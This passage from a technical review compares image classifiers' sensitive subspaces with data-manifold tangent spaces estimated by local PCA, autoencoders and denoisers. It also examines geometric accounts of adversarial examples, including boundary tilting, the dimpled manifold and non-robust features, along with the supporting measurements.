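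Tron and Fioresi call the dataset comparison "not quantitatively conclusive" and present it as a proof of concept. They are also more cautious about the data leaf than the original paper, which Fioresi co-wrote. They write that it could not settle how the foliation relates to the manifold hypothesis, so using the foliation to reduce the dimension of data "remains then a conjecture". Novelli and colleagues, including Tron and Fioresi, still cite the experiments as evidence of a link between leaves and data, but leave the nature of that link to future work.

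## Tangent spaces computed from the data, and whether the classifier's agree

A more direct comparison between classifier and data is between the classifier's sensitive subspace D_x at a single image x and the data manifold's tangent space there, T_x. Nobody has a formula for the set of natural images, so T_x has to be computed from examples, without using the classifier. In this comparison, "off-manifold" is meant in the data-based sense of perpendicular to T_x.

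### Local PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Local PCA applies it to the neighbourhood of one point:

1. Find the k images in the dataset that are nearest to x.
2. Stack them as the rows of a matrix with k rows and n columns.
3. Subtract the average row from every row.
4. Take the singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors are perpendicular directions in input space, and each singular value measures how far the neighbours spread along its direction.
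5. Keep the d vectors with the largest singular values. They form an estimated basis of T_x.

Choosing k is the hard part. Suppose the data lie near a circle of radius 1 and x is its top point, (0, 1), where the true tangent is horizontal. Noise has moved some of the other points by about 0.04. The six nearest neighbours of x, in order of distance, are (−0.03, 0.96), (0.03, 1.04), (−0.3, 0.95), (0.3, 0.95), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0).

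| Neighbours used | Angle between estimated and true tangent | Singular values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 53° | 0.07 and 0 |
| 4 | 0.8° | 0.43 and 0.08 |
| 6 | 37° | 1.39 and 0.37 |

With two neighbours, the centred rows are (−0.03, −0.04) and (0.03, 0.04), so the estimate follows the noise. Four neighbours give nearly the right answer. Adding the last two neighbours, which lie far down the right side of the circle, tilts the estimate by 37 degrees because of the circle's curvature. Two matching points on the left would remove the tilt, but the second singular value would still be large and would wrongly suggest a second dimension.

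The maximum size of a neighbourhood depends on the manifold's reach, τ. Every point closer to the manifold than τ has a single nearest point on it (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, 2026). For a circle or sphere, the reach is the radius. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) cites a 1959 inequality by Federer, which states that a manifold point at distance h from x is at most h²/(2τ) away from the tangent space at x. Curvature can therefore tilt the estimated tangent space by roughly h/(2τ), while noise of size s tilts it by roughly s/h. These tilts are equal when h = √(2sτ), which is 0.28 in the example, close to the distance of the third and fourth neighbours.

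Image datasets rarely have enough points for a good choice of neighbourhood radius. On a 20-dimensional manifold, halving the radius cuts the number of neighbours by a factor of about a million, and CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class.

### The Jacobian of a decoder

A generative model can supply the missing neighbours. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. If the code has d numbers, the decoder's outputs form a surface of at most d dimensions in input space. Each column of the decoder's Jacobian gives the rate at which every pixel changes with one of the code's numbers. If the columns are linearly independent, they span the surface's tangent space.

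Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, used this method in two ways. For digits, they trained an autoencoder with a code of ten numbers, decoded random codes into new images of 32 by 32 pixels, and labelled these with another network. The resulting dataset, MNIST32, contains only generated images, so every image lies on a known ten-dimensional surface. For CIFAR-10, they replaced each photograph with its reconstruction from a code of 144 numbers.

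The tangent spaces are exact for the decoder's surface, but that surface is only a stand-in for the data manifold, and the experimenter chooses its dimension. Bordt and colleagues could not use the best autoencoders available because those need codes nearly as long as the image. With such a code, nearly every direction would count as tangent, so the comparison with a classifier would be uninformative.

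### Normal directions from a denoiser

A network trained to remove noise also contains information about T_x. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, considered the denoiser r that minimises the mean squared error on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. They proved that for small σ

r(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x), with an error that shrinks faster than σ²,

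where p is the probability density of the data. The gradient ∇log p is called the score. Subtracting the input from the denoiser's output and dividing by σ² therefore gives an estimate of the score, although nobody supplied the network with p.

Data confined to a manifold have no ordinary density on R^n, but noisy data do. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expanded the log-density of the noisy images for small σ. Let π(x) be the point of the manifold nearest to x. The leading term is

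−‖x − π(x)‖² / (2σ²),

and its gradient is (π(x) − x)/σ². The score near the manifold therefore points straight at the nearest manifold point, and r(x) is approximately π(x). How common different images are along the manifold affects only a later term, which lacks the factor 1/σ². With σ = 0.01 that factor is 10,000, so a denoiser can get the shape of the manifold right while still being badly wrong about the frequencies of images on it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues obtain a similar decomposition at small noise, with an additional term for curvature.

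The point on the circle nearest to x = (0, 1.1) is (0, 1). Moving x slightly to the side moves the nearest point 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 times as far, and moving x slightly up or down does not move it. The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser therefore has eigenvalues of about 0.91 along the tangent and about 0 perpendicular to it. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* proves a general version: the Jacobian is of order 1 in tangent directions and of order (σ/τ)² in normal ones. The Jacobian of the score can be used equally well, but there the tangent directions have the small eigenvalues and the normal directions the large ones. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that the Jacobian of a learned score is not exactly symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular.

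Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimate the tangent space without the Jacobian. They make slightly noisy copies of an image, four times as many as it has pixels, and compute the score at each copy with a diffusion model. The scores point back towards the manifold, so together they span the normal space. The matrix of scores therefore has large singular values for normal directions and small ones for tangent directions. The number of small ones estimates the dimension of the manifold, and their singular vectors span T_x.

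They compared the resulting dimensions with those from three other methods. Probabilistic PCA, in the last column, fits a single flat subspace to the whole dataset.

| Data | True dimension | Diffusion model | Nearest neighbours | Local PCA | Probabilistic PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winding curve in R^100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 98 |
| Artificial images of squares | 100 | 100 | 34 | 78 | 99 |
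| Artificial images of blurred spots | 100 | 98 | 35 | 18 | 985 |
| MNIST | unknown | 152 | 13 | 38 | 706 |

Local PCA overestimates the dimension of the curve and underestimates that of the spots, so no constant factor can correct it. The diffusion method does well where the true dimension is known. For MNIST, its estimates range from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. To support the figure of 152, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths and found that codes longer than that reduced the reconstruction error only a little further. However, each digit's figure is the highest estimate over many images. Stanczuk and colleagues chose the maximum because it worked best in controlled tests, but on real data it also picks up any estimate inflated by an imperfect score.

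*GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines local PCA with a diffusion model. It perturbs the random noise from which the model generates an image, generates a new image from each perturbed version, and applies PCA to the differences from the original image. This method can generate as many neighbours as needed, as close to the original as needed. The paper's bound on the error of the estimated tangent space has one part for the images' distance from the manifold and another for curvature. The curvature part shrinks in proportion to the perturbation. The distance part stays the same, whereas in ordinary local PCA the effect of noise grows as the neighbourhood shrinks. The distance part doesn't grow because the paper assumes that similar starting noise leads to similar displacements from the manifold, which largely cancel in the differences.

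They do this to edit images. After each small step along the estimated tangent space, they add noise and denoise to return to the manifold. *Representation Learning* (2012) already describes a similar way to sample from autoencoders, which alternates between adding noise mostly along the estimated tangent plane and projecting back by reconstructing.

### What agreement can mean

For a ten-class model, D_x has at most nine dimensions, and T_x probably has more. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the natural images in single CIFAR-10 classes from the distances to the two nearest neighbours. They found about 20 (21 for cats and 23 for trucks), which is a lower bound, like other nearest-neighbour estimates. The same method gave about 45 for full-size photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

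They also report a participation ratio of about 10 for the CIFAR-10 classes. If λ_1, ..., λ_n are the variances of the images along their principal directions, this ratio is (λ_1 + ... + λ_n)² / (λ_1² + ... + λ_n²), which equals m when m directions share all the variance equally. It describes the spread of a whole class, not the dimension of a tangent space. For example, a winding curve can have a large participation ratio even though its tangent space at each point is a line.

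A nine-dimensional D_x cannot contain a 20-dimensional T_x, so the only agreement worth testing is whether D_x lies inside T_x. If it does, the classifier responds only to changes that occur in real images, and ignores some of those. For instance, a digit classifier should ignore slant, although slant is a tangent direction. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make a related distinction between the data manifold and a "signal manifold", which leaves out the parts of an image that are independent of its label, such as the background behind a cat or dog. They argue that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal manifold.

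Their argument assumes that the gradients of the class densities are tangent to the data manifold. The expansion by Li and colleagues shows when this is a problem. For two classes A and B, the optimal classifier compares log-densities. If both classes lie on the same manifold, the large distance terms are equal and cancel, so the remaining gradient runs along the manifold. If each class has its own manifold, as Brown, Caterini and colleagues propose, the distance terms do not cancel. The gradient of the difference between the log-densities is then, to leading order,

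(π_A(x) − π_B(x)) / σ²,

where π_A(x) and π_B(x) are the points nearest to x on the two manifolds. For two parallel lines in the plane, one per class, this vector is perpendicular to both lines. Any correct classifier has to respond to that direction, so a lack of agreement with T_x is not always a fault.

### Measured alignment of input gradients

Let a be an input gradient, such as the gradient of a logit or of a class probability, and let P be the matrix that projects vectors onto T_x. The fraction of the squared length of a that lies in T_x is

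α = ‖Pa‖² / ‖a‖².

It is 1 if a is tangent to the data manifold and 0 if a is perpendicular to it. The average for a random direction is d/n, so only values above this indicate a relation between the classifier and the data.

Bordt and colleagues measured the fraction of length, ‖Pa‖/‖a‖, for which the chance level is about √(d/n). The table also shows the squares of their averages, which are slightly lower than the averages of α would be, because the square of an average is less than the average of the squares.

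| Images and training | Mean fraction of length | Squared | Chance level d/n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST32, ordinary training | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| MNIST32, adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

After ordinary training, alignment on MNIST32 is about ten times the chance level, but about 90% of the gradient's squared length is still in directions off the manifold. On CIFAR-10, alignment is only slightly above chance when averaged over the images in their user study. Adversarial training increased alignment on every dataset where they tried it.

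On MNIST32, the fraction starts at the chance level, rises quickly in the first steps of training, and then falls as the network fits the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevents this decline. A network trained on random labels also became aligned, so part of the effect comes from the images alone.

Bordt and colleagues showed participants the tangent and perpendicular components of gradients side by side 600 times and asked which was more structured. Participants chose the tangent component 580 times and never chose the perpendicular one. For an image of a 3, the tangent component typically marks where extra ink would turn it into an 8.

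Bordt and colleagues worked in input space, using the gradient of the predicted class's logit. This gradient need not lie in D_x, because it can include a part that is common to all the logits and that softmax cancels. They also used generated or reconstructed images, and trained the classifiers on these instead of the originals.

Srinivas and colleagues worked with probabilities instead, and measured responses to noise. Small Gaussian noise u changes the output by about aᵀu, and the mean square of this is proportional to ‖a‖². If only the component of the noise orthogonal to T_x is kept, the mean square is proportional to ‖a − Pa‖². The second mean square divided by the first is 1 − α, so a model whose gradients align with T_x is relatively insensitive to small off-manifold noise. They prove this equivalence in the limit of vanishing noise. For larger noise, it depends on how strongly the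 manifold curves.

They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, using several methods that discourage sensitivity, and estimated T_x with an autoencoder. They compared the networks' responses to random perturbations along T_x and perpendicular to it. One of the training methods adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient. As this penalty grew, the response to off-manifold perturbations fell steadily, while the on-manifold response at first hardly changed. With still stronger penalties, the on-manifold response also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

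They explain this pattern by splitting the penalty. The squared length of a gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Reducing the on-manifold part makes the training images harder to tell apart, but reducing the off-manifold part doesn't lower training accuracy.

With little or no penalty, the networks responded more strongly to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. If the perturbations had equal length, α was below its chance level of d/n, since the response to a random step is stronger off the manifold exactly when α is less than d/n. Bordt and colleagues found α slightly above chance on the same dataset. The discrepancy could come from the different networks, autoencoders and outputs in the two experiments, or from Bordt and colleagues training their classifier on reconstructions. Neither result suggests strong agreement for an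 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

Srinivas and colleagues also found that the gradients of moderately robust networks resemble the score of a diffusion model. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the gradients are tangent to the manifold, because the score is nearly perpendicular to the manifold at low noise. Their CIFAR-10 comparison used a noise level of 0.5, which may be too high for this low-noise result to apply.

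### Alignment in hidden layers

Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, report stronger alignment, but inside the network. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. For each layer, they computed the principal components of its activity and the Jacobian of the output with respect to that activity. During training, the Jacobian became concentrated in relatively few of these components, although capturing it still took many more components than capturing the activity.

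Their principal components describe the activity over many images, so they span a single flat subspace rather than a tangent space at each image. The tangent directions of a curved manifold can vary from point to point and together span a large subspace. A gradient can lie in that subspace and still be perpendicular to the manifold at a given image. The result therefore does not show that D_x lies in T_x, either in the hidden layers or at the input.

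### Why training need not produce agreement

Suppose that the training images lie in a subspace S of R^n that contains the origin, and that the first layer of the network computes Wx + b. For a single image x, the gradient of the training loss with respect to W is

δxᵀ,

where δ is the column of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Let q be a direction perpendicular to S. Then (δxᵀ)q = δ(xᵀq) = 0 for every training image. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of such matrices to W, so Wq keeps its random initial value W_0 q throughout training.

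The logit Jacobian is J_s = A(x)W, where A(x) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the first layer's outputs. The response to q is therefore A(x)W_0 q. Training can change the size of this response by changing A(x), but nothing in training pushes the response to zero. Kang and colleagues use the same argument for hidden layers and describe the response to perpendicular perturbations as essentially undefined by training.

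The leftover weights are large enough to matter. If each initial weight has variance 1/n, a common choice, the weight vector of one unit has an expected squared length of 1. With n = 784 and a ten-dimensional S, 774/784 of this squared length, or 99%, is perpendicular to S and never changes. The part inside S has to grow to a length of about 1 before half of the squared length is tangent to the data. The perpendicular part makes the network vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations.

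The result depends on the training method. Weight decay multiplies W by a number slightly below 1 at every step, so it gradually shrinks Wq towards zero. Srinivas and colleagues point out that, in linear models, weight decay leaves the weights entirely in the span of the data. The widely used Adam optimiser rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its updates no longer have the form δxᵀ and can change Wq. The argument is also of little use for the first layer of a convolutional network, whose weights are applied only to small patches of an image, because patches from ordinary photographs can vary in every direction available to them, even if whole images cannot.

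Real image data do not lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace either. The probabilistic PCA estimate for MNIST was 706 of 784 dimensions, so few directions are perpendicular to all the digits, and most of the normal directions at one digit occur as differences between others. Training changes the weights in those directions to fit the other digits, so the classifier's response to them need not vanish at the images where they are normal. Bordt and colleagues prove this with a curve that runs along the edges of a cube, alternately parallel and perpendicular to the first axis. The label is the sign of the first coordinate. The classifier with the widest margin makes no errors, and its gradient points along the first axis everywhere, so it is tangent to the curve at more than 49% of the points and perpendicular to it at more than 49%.

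## Adversarial perturbations and the two meanings of "off the manifold"

Many researchers explain adversarial perturbations by saying that they lead off the manifold, meaning the data manifold. In the model-based sense, where the manifold is a leaf, the shortest perturbations stay on it.

### Gradient steps and the leaf

To first order, a perturbation changes the prediction only through its component in the sensitive subspace D_x. The simplest attack moves an image of class y along the gradient of −log p_y, which is −g_y. Since g_y is one of the vectors that span D_x, this step is on-leaf. Inside a linear region, the shortest perturbation that makes class j overtake class i points along a_j − a_i, the difference between their logit gradients. This difference also lies in D_x.

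Many attacks limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length. The best first-order step then changes every pixel by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. This step generally does not lie in D_x. If the entries of the gradient are normally distributed, about 64% of the step's squared length is along the gradient. Nearly all the rest is in kernel directions, because a ten-class D_x has at most eight other dimensions. If almost all of the gradient is spread equally over 50 of 784 pixels, the share along the gradient is only about 6%.

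Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, attribute the static-like look of adversarial perturbations to this sign step, which changes unimportant background pixels as much as important ones. Perturbations limited by total length tend to follow the outline of the object instead.

Adversarial examples are not off-leaf in general. The kernel component of a sign step has no first-order effect, so removing it gives a shorter perturbation that works equally well to first order, though some pixels may then exceed the per-pixel limit. A perturbation that looks noisy is not necessarily off the leaf either. The noisy images that Grementieri and Fioresi reached along kernel directions kept their original class.

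These statements hold for short steps. Over longer distances D_x changes direction, so a perturbation built from several on-leaf steps may not lie in the D_x of the original image. To test how much this matters, Tron and colleagues compared two attacks of the same total length in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*. One takes a single straight step along the eigenvector of G(x) with the largest eigenvalue. The other takes two steps and corrects its direction between them.

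In a test on 5,000 random points, the two-step attack fooled a small sigmoid network trained on XOR more often than the other attack did, by up to half a percentage point over the whole square and up to almost one point near the centre, where the leaves curve most. On MNIST, the two attacks hardly differed for very short perturbations. The two-step attack did much better at intermediate lengths, but the approximations behind it broke down at large ones.

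Tron and colleagues conclude that the curvature of the leaves matters for robustness, but their comparison doesn't isolate curvature. Even on a flat leaf, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue changes as the probabilities change, so a second evaluation of G would help. Their MNIST network also uses ReLUs, so its leaves can bend only at the boundaries between linear regions.

### One perturbation, on-leaf and off-manifold

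Suppose that one class of data is at (+1, 0, ..., 0) and the other at (−1, 0, ..., 0) in a space of 10,001 dimensions. Take the first axis, which passes through both, as the data manifold. A linear classifier computes the score

x_1 + 0.1 (x_2 + ... + x_10001)

and chooses the class by its sign. It makes no errors on the data.

The gradient of the score is w = (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1) everywhere, and its squared length is 1 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 101. The decision boundary is at distance 1 from each class along the data manifold, but only 1/√101, or about 0.0995, along w. Subtracting w/101 from a point in the positive class moves it to the boundary, changing x_1 by 0.0099 and every other coordinate by 0.00099. Only 1/101 of the squared length of this perturbation is along the data manifold, and the other 99% is off it.

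The same perturbation is entirely on-leaf, because with two classes D_x is the line spanned by w and the leaves are the straight lines parallel to w. The table compares this perturbation with two others that start from the point (+1, 0, ..., 0).

| Direction | Squared length off the data manifold | Squared length off the leaf | Distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along −w | 99% | 0% | 0.0995 |
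| Along the first axis, towards the other class | 0% | 99% | 1 |
| Equal and opposite changes to x_2 and x_3 | 100% | 100% | never reached |

A path through the data from one class to the other therefore runs mostly in kernel directions. The two meanings of "off the manifold" would coincide here only if the classifier had zero weight on all the other coordinates.

The 99% should be compared with the figure for a random direction, which has on average only 1/10,001 of its squared length along the data manifold. The share for w is about 99 times larger, so a gradient can be overwhelmingly off-manifold and still reflect the data.

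### The off-manifold account

From here on, "off-manifold" means only "off the data manifold". According to the off-manifold account, training determines how a classifier behaves on the data manifold but leaves its behaviour just off the manifold largely unconstrained, and adversarial perturbations work by moving inputs into that unconstrained region. Researchers developed this account between about 2016 and 2024, and some of its premises are better supported than others.

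One premise is that a classifier can classify all the data correctly even when its boundary passes very close to them. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proves this for linear classifiers. If the data don't vary in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction by any angle less than 90 degrees changes no classifications. Tilting also has little effect if the data vary only slightly in that direction. With a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the classifications. The paper measures the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line through the class means, which is 84 degrees in a 10,001-dimensional example.

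Tanay and Griffin deny that a high input dimension is enough by itself to explain adversarial perturbations. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that many tiny changes to a high-dimensional input add up to a large change in the output. Tanay and Griffin reply that the output also grows with the number of pixels. When they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible as before.

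They also constructed a problem with 10,000 pixels and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is all black or all white. The output of the classifier they trained did not depend on the left half, so moving an image to the decision boundary meant turning its right half visibly grey.

Another premise is that many directions lead off the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasises the codimension, which is the dimension n of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold. A classifier that withstands every perturbation of length up to ε must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the data manifold. The tube has n dimensions even if the manifold has only ten, so data on the manifold cover little of it.

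Codimension makes errors possible, but the learning method determines whether they occur. In the 10,001-dimensional example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest data point has its boundary at distance 1 no matter how many coordinates we add. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove robustness guarantees for such nearest-neighbour classifiers when the data sample the manifold densely enough.

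The account must therefore also explain why neural networks develop large gradients perpendicular to the data. Shamir and colleagues picture the boundary as a pliable sheet that moves very close to the data manifold early in training and later forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The dimples can be shallow because the perpendicular gradient is steep. In their experiment with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the picture, but the distance doesn't show in which direction the boundary is close.

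Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, give a proof for a special case in which the data lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, the network has one hidden layer of m units, and training changes only the first layer. The weights perpendicular to the data again keep their initial values, so for an input with k active units, the perpendicular part of the gradient is a sum of k random vectors. With standard initial weights, its expected squared length is (k/m)(n − d)/n, and the actual squared length is at least half of that with probability at least 1 − exp(−(n − d)/16). For 784 pixels, a ten-dimensional subspace and half the units active, this lower bound corresponds to a length of 0.497.

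A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a short step changes the class, because units may switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore gives a single perpendicular direction that works for every point of the subspace, although the length needed varies. The theorem requires n − d ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²n), which Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation of their proof. With 784 pixels, this condition allows at most three hidden units.

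In experiments that go beyond their theorem, Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. When they reduced the first layer's initial weights, attacks perpendicular to the data subspace needed longer perturbations, while the length needed within the subspace hardly changed. This is good evidence that leftover weights cause vulnerability when the data lie exactly in a flat subspace. They don't settle whether the same is true for a curved manifold.

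The size of this effect depends on how much leftover weight there is. In the 10,001-dimensional example, initial weights with variance 1/n would typically be about 0.01, not 0.1. The boundary would then be at distance 0.71, so the off-manifold directions would shorten the smallest perturbation by less than a third.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, relate the attack strength to the gap between n and the dimension of the data. For two-layer ReLU networks, they prove that the gap doesn't harm accuracy on new data but makes the network more vulnerable off the manifold. Vulnerability also grows with the gap in the linear example. With 100 extra coordinates of weight 0.1, the boundary is at distance 0.71, and changing every coordinate by about 0.09 reaches it. With 10,000 extra coordinates, the distance is 0.0995 and the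 change per coordinate is 0.001.

Haldar and colleagues also describe on-manifold attacks as those that people can perceive and off-manifold attacks as those they can't. This is an extra assumption, and it doesn't always hold. For example, turning one corner pixel white in an image of a digit moves the image off the manifold, but anyone can see the change.

### How far off the manifold real perturbations are

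Shamir and colleagues measured adversarial perturbations on three datasets, using autoencoders to estimate the tangent spaces. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its projection onto the tangent space, so a larger ratio means the perturbation points more off the manifold. They then repeated the attacks with every step confined either to the tangent space or to the directions perpendicular to it. The last two columns give the average distance of the resulting adversarial examples, relative to those from an unrestricted attack.

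| Dataset | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Distance of on-manifold attack | Distance of off-manifold attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

A ratio of 3.68 means that about 7% of the perturbation's squared length is tangent to the manifold. More than 90% is off-manifold on all three datasets, so an attack loses almost nothing by staying perpendicular to the data. But a random direction is about as far off-manifold, and only the CIFAR-10 perturbations had a smaller tangent component than a random vector would.

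On-manifold attacks must be longer because of the same ratio, so their length isn't separate evidence. If a classifier is linear and a fraction α of its squared gradient norm lies in some subspace, an attack confined to that subspace must be 1/√α times as long as an unrestricted one. This is why the third and fourth columns nearly agree. The measurements support the claim that most of the gradient is off-manifold, but they aren't evidence that training steers it there.

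The tangent spaces also belong to an estimated manifold that misses the photographs by more than the length of the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstructions were on average 7.88 units from the photographs, while an unrestricted attack needed a perturbation of only about 0.3. The mean squared error that Shamir and colleagues report implies a smaller distance, about 0.55, but that is still larger than the perturbation.

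Even so, people can interpret the tangent components. When an attack changed the classification of an 8 to a 2, the tangent component darkened the strokes that close the two loops of the 8. The perpendicular component was hard to interpret, although it accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarially trained networks have more readable gradients because the training removes boundary tilting, which would bring the gradients closer to the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues measured higher alignment after adversarial training, which fits this conjecture.

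### Errors on the manifold

Adversarial examples can also exist when the data manifold has almost as many dimensions as the input space. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. Each sphere has only one perpendicular direction at every point. They proved a bound, which holds for any model, relating the error rate on the spheres to the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Their trained networks came close to this bound.

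The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere is close to any region that isn't extremely small. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, two random points are typically about 1.41 apart. If a classifier errs on 0.1% of the sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.14, which it reaches when the errors form a single round cap. With an error rate of one in a million, the maximum is still only about 0.21. A classifier can therefore be very accurate and still have an error close to almost every point.

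The bound doesn't apply if the error rate is zero. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that the training data covered the spheres too sparsely, and that adversarial examples exist even when a classifier classifies the whole manifold correctly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the spheres from the distances between data points. Two points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart, and a small perturbation barely changes this distance. The errors in the networks of Gilmer and colleagues therefore result from how the networks learned, not from an unavoidable property of the spheres.

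The two accounts are compatible. According to Shamir and colleagues, 2019 work by David Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples are off-manifold and treated on-manifold ones as generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on new test images. More training data should then reduce the on-manifold errors, but needn't affect the off-manifold ones.

### Features that people don't notice

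Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2019. They suggested that images may contain patterns that people ignore but that still predict the class. A classifier that uses these non-robust features is vulnerable because a small perturbation can reverse them. Shamir and colleagues describe and answer this explanation.

In a simplified version of their main experiment, they started with a network trained to tell cats from guacamole. They perturbed every cat image until the network classified it as guacamole, and vice versa. They then trained a new network only on the perturbed images, using the first network's labels, all of which would look wrong to a person. The new network still classified a significant fraction of ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained something that carries over to real images of cats and guacamole.

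A small change to the 10,001-dimensional example shows how this differs from the off-manifold account. Let each of the last 10,000 coordinates be +0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, instead of zero. With the same weights as before, these coordinates contribute 10 to the score of a positive point, and the first coordinate contributes 1. Changing every coordinate by about 0.011 still moves the point to the boundary, but about half of the squared length of this change is along the line through the two classes, so an imperceptible perturbation can be largely on-manifold.

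Shamir and colleagues consider the two explanations complementary and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. But a feature that predicts the class must vary among real images, so it can't be strictly perpendicular to all the data. If that variation is faint, an autoencoder with a short code may discard it, and the feature would then be wrongly counted as off-manifold. The ratios in the table can't distinguish faint but predictive features from directions in which real images never vary.

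They also offer a geometric explanation of the experiment. The perturbations move cats to one side of the data manifold and guacamole to the other. If the new network's boundary follows the displaced images closely, it ends up near the old boundary, with dimples in the same places, and classifies the originals correctly. A flat boundary along the original manifold would also separate the displaced images perfectly, but the original images would lie on it, so accuracy on them would be no better than chance.

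### Evidence from 2026

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers trained on the same images at different resolutions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. In both standard and more robust architectures, adversarial examples became easier to construct as the resolution rose.

This seems to support theories that derive adversarial examples from high-dimensional geometry alone, but the images violated an assumption of those theories. A bound by Shafahi and colleagues, for instance, applies to pixel values between 0 and 1 and to a class whose probability density never exceeds U. If the classifier assigns less than half of the input space to that class, the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε is at least

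1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the space, U is 1 and the bound exceeds 99% at ε = 1. If the class occupies a very small volume, U is very large and the bound is uninformative. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the classes' volume shrank exponentially as the resolution increased.

The result fits the codimension argument, since extra pixels probably add more directions to the input space than to the set of real images. It also goes beyond Tanay and Griffin's experiment with enlarged digits, where resolution made no difference to a linear classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the cause is how geometry and data interact or the network architecture.

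In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular perturbations of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they found the closest boundary point they could, then the closest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. For normally trained networks, even the fiftieth perturbation was not noticeable.

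This limits the claim that adversarial perturbations are on-leaf. D_x has at most nine dimensions, so it can contain on average at most 9/50, or 18%, of the squared length of 50 perpendicular perturbations. At least 82% is therefore off-leaf at the original image. These perturbations work because D_x changes within a short distance, which a first-order argument doesn't account for. The shortest perturbation may still be mostly on-leaf.

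Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther from the images, which agrees with the prediction of Shamir and colleagues that such training deepens the dimples. But it also made the boundaries flatter, which disagrees with their expectation that deeper dimples require sharper turns.

The off-manifold account has more difficulty explaining why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another. Shamir and colleagues call this their main open problem. Suppose two linear classifiers in the original 10,001-dimensional example both have weight 1 on the first coordinate, but each has independently chosen random weights of +0.1 or −0.1 on the others. The shortest adversarial perturbation for one changes the other's score by only about 0.01 on average, when a change of 1 is needed. If adversarial directions came only from random initial weights,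 they would rarely transfer. Their frequent transfer suggests that networks learn some of them from the data.

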